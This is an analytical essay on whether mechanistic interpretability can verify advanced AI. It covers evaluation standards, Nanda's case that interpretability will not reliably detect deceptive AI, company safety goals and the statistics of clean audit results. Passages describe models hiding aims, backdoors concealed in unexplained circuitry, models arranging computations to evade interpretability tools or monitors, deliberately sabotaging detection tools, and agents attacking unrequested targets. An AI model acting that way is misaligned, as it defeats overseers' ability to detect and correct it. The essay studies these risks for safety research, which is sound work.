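This is what maturation should look like, because the mechanism survived, later researchers built on it, and the claim about its importance became more precise. But the success is incomplete. Segerie cites a strict test in which an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered 86% of the model's performance after researchers had refined it four times.

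One famous success doesn't vindicate the whole field either, since choosing it is as selective as choosing five failures. Potts credits that discovery with helping engineers design better state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. This is a practical benefit of the research, though not a safety benefit.

### Corrections that become standards

Supporters of the field can also argue that corrections improve later work. A correction exposes a type of mistake, researchers adopt a test for it, and later claims have to pass that test. Training probes on random labels is a good example. *Reading Without a Reader* likewise compared each model's best induction head with 24 randomly chosen heads.

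In November 2026, Barez and colleagues combined many such tests into a single framework. It covers whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, and whether the result is stable when researchers change things that shouldn't matter. It also covers whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people to predict or repair the model. For a proposed circuit *S*, two of the scores are

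necessity = 1 − (performance with *S* disabled / normal performance),

sufficiency = performance with everything except *S* disabled / normal performance.

These scores resolve the two-part puzzle from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where either A or B is enough to make the output 1. Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1. With B disabled, A still produces the right output, so "A alone" has a sufficiency of 1. With A disabled, B produces it, so the necessity of "A alone" is 0. Unlike either part alone, "A and B together" scores 1 on both measures. The entire network would too, so researchers also need to report how small their circuit is.

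Barez and colleagues write that real circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Most of these standards aren't shared yet, which weakens the standards argument. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and poor reproducibility among the problems of current research. They admit that running all their tests may take too many resources for large studies and that some pass marks are arbitrary. Six months earlier, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argued that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. They want to judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability.

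Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain why a published standard may change little. They distinguish the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true from the qualities that researchers reward in practice. In their review of four methods, they found that researchers often neglect simplicity, general laws, and the ability to connect separate observations. They measure the last of these, for observations already made, as

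log [ P(all observations together | *E*) / product of P(each observation | *E*) ],

where *E* is the explanation. Suppose *E* gives each of two results a probability of 0.5 but implies that they occur together or not at all. If both occur, the score is log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69. A list of unrelated neuron labels scores zero however accurate it is, because no label makes another more likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat such qualities as signs of truth. Researchers could test that by checking whether explanations with high scores replicate more often.

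### The excuse of youth

Interpretability is young and small compared with genetics or biology, so its supporters can apply Lipton's point that early errors are unsurprising. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* opens with a sceptic who thinks current work is far from useful but admits that it is hard to be confident a new field won't work.

Potts adds that people once dismissed number theory, information theory and neural networks as irrelevant. But he picked fields that succeeded, and parapsychology, which did not, was also once young and widely dismissed. He also argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. This is a better argument, though it gives reason to expect easier experiments, not short explanations.

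Calling the errors "normal science" has the same flaw as claiming that every science matures eventually, because supporters can keep repeating either claim whatever the record. But the claim about induction heads could have failed in the next model somebody examined.

The field's youth is also a reason not to rely on it soon. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* says that strange and powerful AI will very likely arrive before researchers have even rough tools for detecting misalignment from a model's internals.

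### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue. With a proper debugger, a programmer can watch the program run and may discover that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may be very different from today's.

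Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal. One test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the explanations, and checks whether the model still performs as well. On the strictest versions of such tests, every existing method scores exactly zero. This is a surprisingly good defence of the field, because a score of zero is unambiguous and anybody can see whether it rises. Gao admits that researchers also have an incentive to avoid stricter tests, since their results will probably look no more impressive than older ones.

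There has been some progress. Tigges and colleagues did fairly well on a test of this kind for single neurons, though doing it for a whole model at once would be far harder. Gao himself points to simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. Circuits from Gao's team for behaviours of similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one, so the comparison exaggerates the progress.

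A commenter under Gao's post raised the most serious objection. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a person must show that no hidden structure in it would change the answer, and nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If Gao would accept approximate answers, it is unclear how his goal differs from the practical approach he criticises. He could reply that approximate answers vary greatly in quality, but he would then have to drop the word "fully".

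### Whether baselines favour shallow methods

Critics of the turn towards practical tasks argue that studying a network's internals is slow and laborious, yet judges compare the results with those of prompting or a simple classifier, which take far less work. The projects that survive are therefore those that improve a score, whether or not anybody has learned how the model works. A language model that describes another model's activations, for example, might do well as a monitor even if it sometimes invents their contents.

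*Balancing rigor and utility* (2026) supports the practical turn but raises a related concern, Goodhart's law. The harder researchers work to improve their score on a stand-in task, the more likely the score is to stop reflecting progress toward the real goal.

But baselines also expose methods that only seem deep, as linear probes did for SAEs. DeepMind's rule in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is to design new methods only after the simplest have failed. This rule favours shallow methods only on tasks where they work.

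The critics therefore have a good point about the choice of tasks, but not about baselines. For instance, audits with planted aims will keep favouring questioning the model until the aims are better hidden. Researchers also need separate tests of understanding, such as necessity and sufficiency, so that a project can get credit for a correct explanation even if it doesn't beat a baseline.

### Disagreements about facts and about how much is enough

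Some of these disputes are about facts, and people on both sides could change their minds as evidence comes in. They include whether the large-scale behaviour of networks can be explained without most of the small-scale detail, whether models will continue to write down the important parts of their reasoning, and whether representation engineering will survive strict controls better than circuit analysis.

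Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A circuit that explains 70% of a behaviour would delight a biologist, and it might give an engineer all she needs to design a better network. It would not be enough for someone who has to show that the model has no backdoor, because the backdoor could be in the other 30%. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly count benefits to safety, while Potts also counts better architectures and insights for linguistics, so they can reach opposite verdicts on the same research.

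The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds, and is over how much money and talent to devote to seeking a full mechanistic understanding of models. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want all mechanistic research to stop, and Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential payoff makes it worth attempting. Funders can support the attempt as a long shot while safety planners assume it will fail.

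## Forecasts that interpretability will verify advanced systems in time

OpenAI and Anthropic both set safety goals for 2027 that depended at least partly on interpretability. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its goal, and Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly how close it is to meeting its own. Anthropic's goal is to detect most problems in a model, and achieving that would still be much less than verifying that the model is safe.

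### Goals for 2026, 2027 and the 2030s

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes its plan to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and use vast computing power to put it to work on the problem. OpenAI first had to check that this researcher was trustworthy, and it wanted to use interpretability to do so. Software would search both the researcher's behaviour and its internals for problems, and OpenAI would test the whole procedure on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

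OpenAI set a high standard for success, including evidence that would "convince the machine learning and safety community". But interpretability was far from ready for its part, as OpenAI's poor results with the neurons of GPT-2 XL had shown earlier that year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, so the outcome is little evidence either way about interpretability.

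In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet "strongly" that within 5 to 10 years it would become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", which he called an "MRI for AI". Gülen (2025) reported the 2027 goal accurately, but the article's headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, described a much more ambitious one.

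It will be hard to judge whether Anthropic has met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, "reliably" has no number attached, and nobody has a list of model problems against which to measure "most". Anthropic could fix this by having someone outside the interpretability team plant, say, 20 kinds of problems in test models, and by stating in advance how many its tools must find and how many false alarms it will accept.

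Anthropic set a more specific goal in February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. In the original wording, kept in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company aimed by 1 October to be using interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts of the goal and "high confidence" in the rest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic calls such goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

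On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. Anthropic then retired the goal without replacing it, while it considers which alignment goals are most effective.

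Anthropic thus reported using interpretability, but the goal was for it to add value. The company may well have met that goal, since steering had already shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score was misleading, but it did not say how often internal evidence had changed a conclusion. Its evidence for meeting another goal, assessed the same day, was much more convincing. That goal required its automated system for finding jailbreaks to match the people in its bug bounty programme, and the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. A similar comparison for interpretability would be easy to set up. One team could write its conclusions from behaviour alone, and a second could then add the internal evidence and record what changed.

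| Goal or forecast | Announced | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve superintelligence alignment, partly with automated interpretability | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in 2024 |
| Anthropic: reliably detect most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | No public score |
| Amodei: an "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030–2035 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods | February 2026 | October 2026 | In regular use, but retired without a measure of added value |

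### What has happened since Amodei's essay

Amodei's optimism rested on recent results, and several of them look weaker now. He cited the 30 million features that sparse autoencoders had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found at most 3% of them. Later control experiments cast doubt on whether models use such features. He also cited the finding that Claude plans its rhymes, which outsiders have only partly been able to check, and the contest in which teams of auditors found a planted problem. AI auditors have since done better on similar tasks with tools that need only a model's outputs.

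He wrote that these results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". But Astral Codex Ten describes the same period as one when the clarity of 2023 had disappeared and researchers were "confused and miserable", before the excitement returned in 2026. A field's mood is evidently a poor basis for a forecast, especially when two informed observers disagree about what it was.

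Amodei's own dates also imply that interpretability could lose what he calls a race with model intelligence. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but his range for the MRI starts in April 2030, more than two years after the end of 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. That would not close the gap if powerful AI arrived on his earliest dates. He answers that the race is not all or nothing because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose, but this argument applies only to detecting problems, not to verifying systems.

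By late 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In September he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down." *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises the essay Amodei had just published, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei's main reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. His change of mind suggests he no longer expects interpretability to keep up unless AI development slows. It doesn't show that he has given up on the 2027 goal, because neither reason is a setback in interpretability.

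### Nanda's case against high reliability

Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He originally wrote the post to argue against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which he admitted he used to believe. He corrected the post after rereading Amodei's essay and seeing that it doesn't quite make this claim.

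Nanda once accepted the argument for interpretability that a deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Amodei similarly compares behavioural tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Nanda now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools. The tools miss things, and researchers can't tell how much because there are no known answers to compare with. Most of the best results come from small or old models. Other reasons concern the networks. Nanda thinks that models contain some clean structure along with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its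 computations so that a particular tool can't read them.

Nanda's most important reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether she would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out. Better tools would reduce most of the other problems, but she still wouldn't know when she could stop looking.

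Nanda still wants more interpretability research. He argues that a method that misses a lot is still valuable if it provides some signal and its errors differ from those of other methods. He also limits his pessimism to research by humans, because he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover.

Nanda was once much more hopeful. He wrote a list of 20 ways interpretability could help, which *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". His pessimism deserves some weight because he helped build the field and has a career in it. But other insiders, such as Leo Gao, have looked at the same record and still think full understanding is worth pursuing.

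### Replies to Nanda

One reply under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests a way to avoid having to prove that a model isn't deceptive. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. The idea is clever because it replaces the search for deception with a system built from parts that people have checked.

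Other commenters were doubtful because existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain, and because researchers may not understand a part as well as they think. When a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations, the exact values it passes on can carry information that no label describes, so the "understood" model could still contain the computation that researchers meant to remove. Even parts that each make sense may do something unexpected together.

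Another reply is that the audits underestimate interpretability. Behavioural methods have done well on test models, but researchers rarely train those models hard to appear friendly. Companies do train their products that way, so a real product's answers may reveal less than a test model's, while its internals may still show the problem. Researchers could check this by training test models so that their planted aims survive many more rounds of questioning, then comparing behavioural methods with interpretability again.

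Some commenters thought Nanda was still too hopeful about the alternatives. He had recommended that another model read a system's written reasoning, but one critic objected that future systems may reason in a form people can't read. Later reports that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning support this objection. A more modest proposal was to use interpretability to check whether written reasoning is faithful, and to make models safer gradually rather than seek a guarantee.

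Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, makes the most optimistic case. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network, that they can increasingly hand tedious work to AI agents, and that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, by its founder's estimate. If so few people have produced the results so far, more people might make much faster progress. But Goodfire also calls the timeline uncertain and says that success is "not guaranteed". Its argument supports more investment in interpretability but doesn't give safety planners a date they can use.

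### What a clean test result proves

Suppose researchers run 300 independent tests on a model and never catch it deceiving anyone. If it deceived people in 1% of such situations and the tests always caught it, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a rate of 1%, a model that held a million conversations a day would deceive people 10,000 times a day. In general, *n* clean tests rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out one deception in a million would take about three million tests.

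Even the 1% limit requires favourable assumptions. If the tests catch only half of all deceptions, 300 clean results rule out only rates above about 2%. If the 300 tests are rewordings of a few scenarios, they provide much less information than 300 independent ones. And if the model recognises the tests, we may learn nothing from the results about what it does elsewhere.

A check that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which problems it can detect. As part of its retired roadmap goal, Anthropic reviewed a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later run again flagged nothing. Planting known conflicts in the sample would help show whether the data was clean or the review missed conflicts.

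The same problem arises when researchers judge a whole system as safe or unsafe. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe systems that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe systems that it passes. If a share *p* of systems is unsafe, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity, then the risk that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

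Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and the specificity is 95%. Of the 900 safe systems, 855 then pass.

| Sensitivity | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 855 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

A clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity reduces the risk from 10% to 1.2%. A tool that found 51% of problems would satisfy the literal wording of Anthropic's goal for 2027, but a clean result from it would only cut the risk roughly in half, to 5.4%.

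Specificity has little effect on the remaining risk. At 90% sensitivity, raising specificity from 95% to 99% would lower that risk only from 1.16% to 1.11%. False alarms take up time and may lead people to ignore a test, but how much a clean result lowers the risk depends mostly on how many cases the test misses.

Sensitivity is also the figure that new evidence is most likely to lower. Researchers first measure it on known cases, and unknown cases are often harder. Probes built on sparse autoencoders lost accuracy on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and rare dictionary entries often switched off when somebody paraphrased the text. Not every correction lowers sensitivity, since tests on random networks mainly expose false positives.

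Researchers need many unsafe systems to show that a tool has high sensitivity. By the rule of 3/*n*, to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of them, they would need to test it on about 300 independent unsafe models and have it catch every one. The largest of the audits described earlier used 56 models with only 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Even a perfect score on 56 independent models would establish a sensitivity of only about 95%, and only for problems like the planted ones. The polygraph had the same weakness, since examiners rarely learned which liars had passed.

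The calculation also shows why Nanda wants several imperfect methods. Suppose behavioural tests have 80% sensitivity and an internal method has 50%, each with 95% specificity. A clean result from the behavioural tests alone leaves a risk of 2.3%. If the two methods miss different systems at random, clean results from both leave a risk of 1.2%, so even a mediocre internal method nearly halves the risk. If the internal method catches only systems that the behavioural tests already catch, it does not reduce the risk. Anthropic's retired goal of producing signal beyond behavioural methods was therefore right, and would be worth restoring with a numerical target.

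### Eighteen months of lag and 4.5 doublings

Each of these figures describes a test when it was measured, and the systems keep changing. The recent corrections in the historical record had a median lag of about 18 months. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 23 (2⁴·⁵) in 18 months. A correction to a claim about a model that can handle two-hour tasks would then arrive when the best models can handle tasks of about 45 hours.

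The four-month estimate is less certain than it sounds. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. It later corrected a modelling problem that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave "roughly every four months". These estimates are not independent, because they draw on the same kind of measurement.

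Task length would grow only about sixfold in 18 months if it doubled every seven months, but about 71-fold if it doubled every 89 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by spring 2026, so nobody can tell from this measure whether the trend has since continued, slowed or accelerated.

Task length is also only a rough guide to how quickly an interpretability result goes out of date. A model that can work 23 times as long is not 23 times as hard to understand, and its network may be no larger. Researchers have found the copying behaviour of induction heads in one model after another, but the readability scores that distinguished trained networks from random ones in small models stopped doing so in larger ones. Researchers need to find out which results carry over to each new generation of models, and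 the next generation arrives before they have finished.

### What could change the lag

AI agents could help correct interpretability claims faster, and they may soon get much better at this. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields, including AI. Checking interpretability claims should benefit more than most research because many checks are routine.

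But the same agents would speed up the development of new models, so automation helps interpretability catch up only if it speeds up checking more than development. The number of doublings that pass before a correction arrives is the lag divided by the doubling time. If automation makes both checking and development twice as fast, the lag falls to nine months and the doubling time to two months, so a correction still arrives 4.5 doublings late. If checking becomes three times as fast and development twice as fast, a correction arrives three doublings late, after tasks have grown eightfold.

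How much safety research benefits from automation will depend partly on how companies allocate their resources. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a Greek news report from September, Anthropic found that Claude could lead about 26% of its research and development tasks under human supervision. The company had recently devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety. That share doesn't suggest that safety research will automatically get most of the benefit from automation, though it also doesn't measure how useful the safety work is.

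Automated research also creates a circular problem, which OpenAI tried to address in its 2023 plan. If a model with a hidden aim helps build the tool that looks for hidden aims, its mistakes may be deliberate. People would need to check the model's work in ways that don't require trusting it, such as by running the tool on planted problems the model has never seen.

A slowdown would help by lengthening the doubling time. The one- or two-year lead that Amodei hoped to gain would allow roughly one round of corrections at the recent median lag. That could be very useful if researchers had a promising detector and needed to find its main weaknesses. It would probably not be enough time to invent a verification method, find its flaws and test a replacement.

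The slowdowns that companies have adopted on their own are much shorter. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian news report, describes Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027. That two-month delay is half a doubling, and it doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic would also bar its staff from using a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training, with an exception for safety research. The exception sensibly gives safety researchers a head start, but two weeks is very little time to interpret a new model. Anthropic plans to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to.

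Better access could shorten the lag without slowing anyone down. Because Anthropic's model is closed, outsiders couldn't run the whole rhyme-planning experiment on it even with another year. Embedded evaluators could do such work if companies let them run experiments as well as read reports. Ball quotes Amodei's explanation that these evaluators are needed because Anthropic's staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

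Other developments could make the lag longer. A new architecture could force researchers to rebuild their tools, and companies could release fewer details as competition increases. If models learn to evade a monitor, researchers would first have to discover that it had stopped working. Anthropic warned in its February goal that interpretability work on new frontier models might not be finished before their release.
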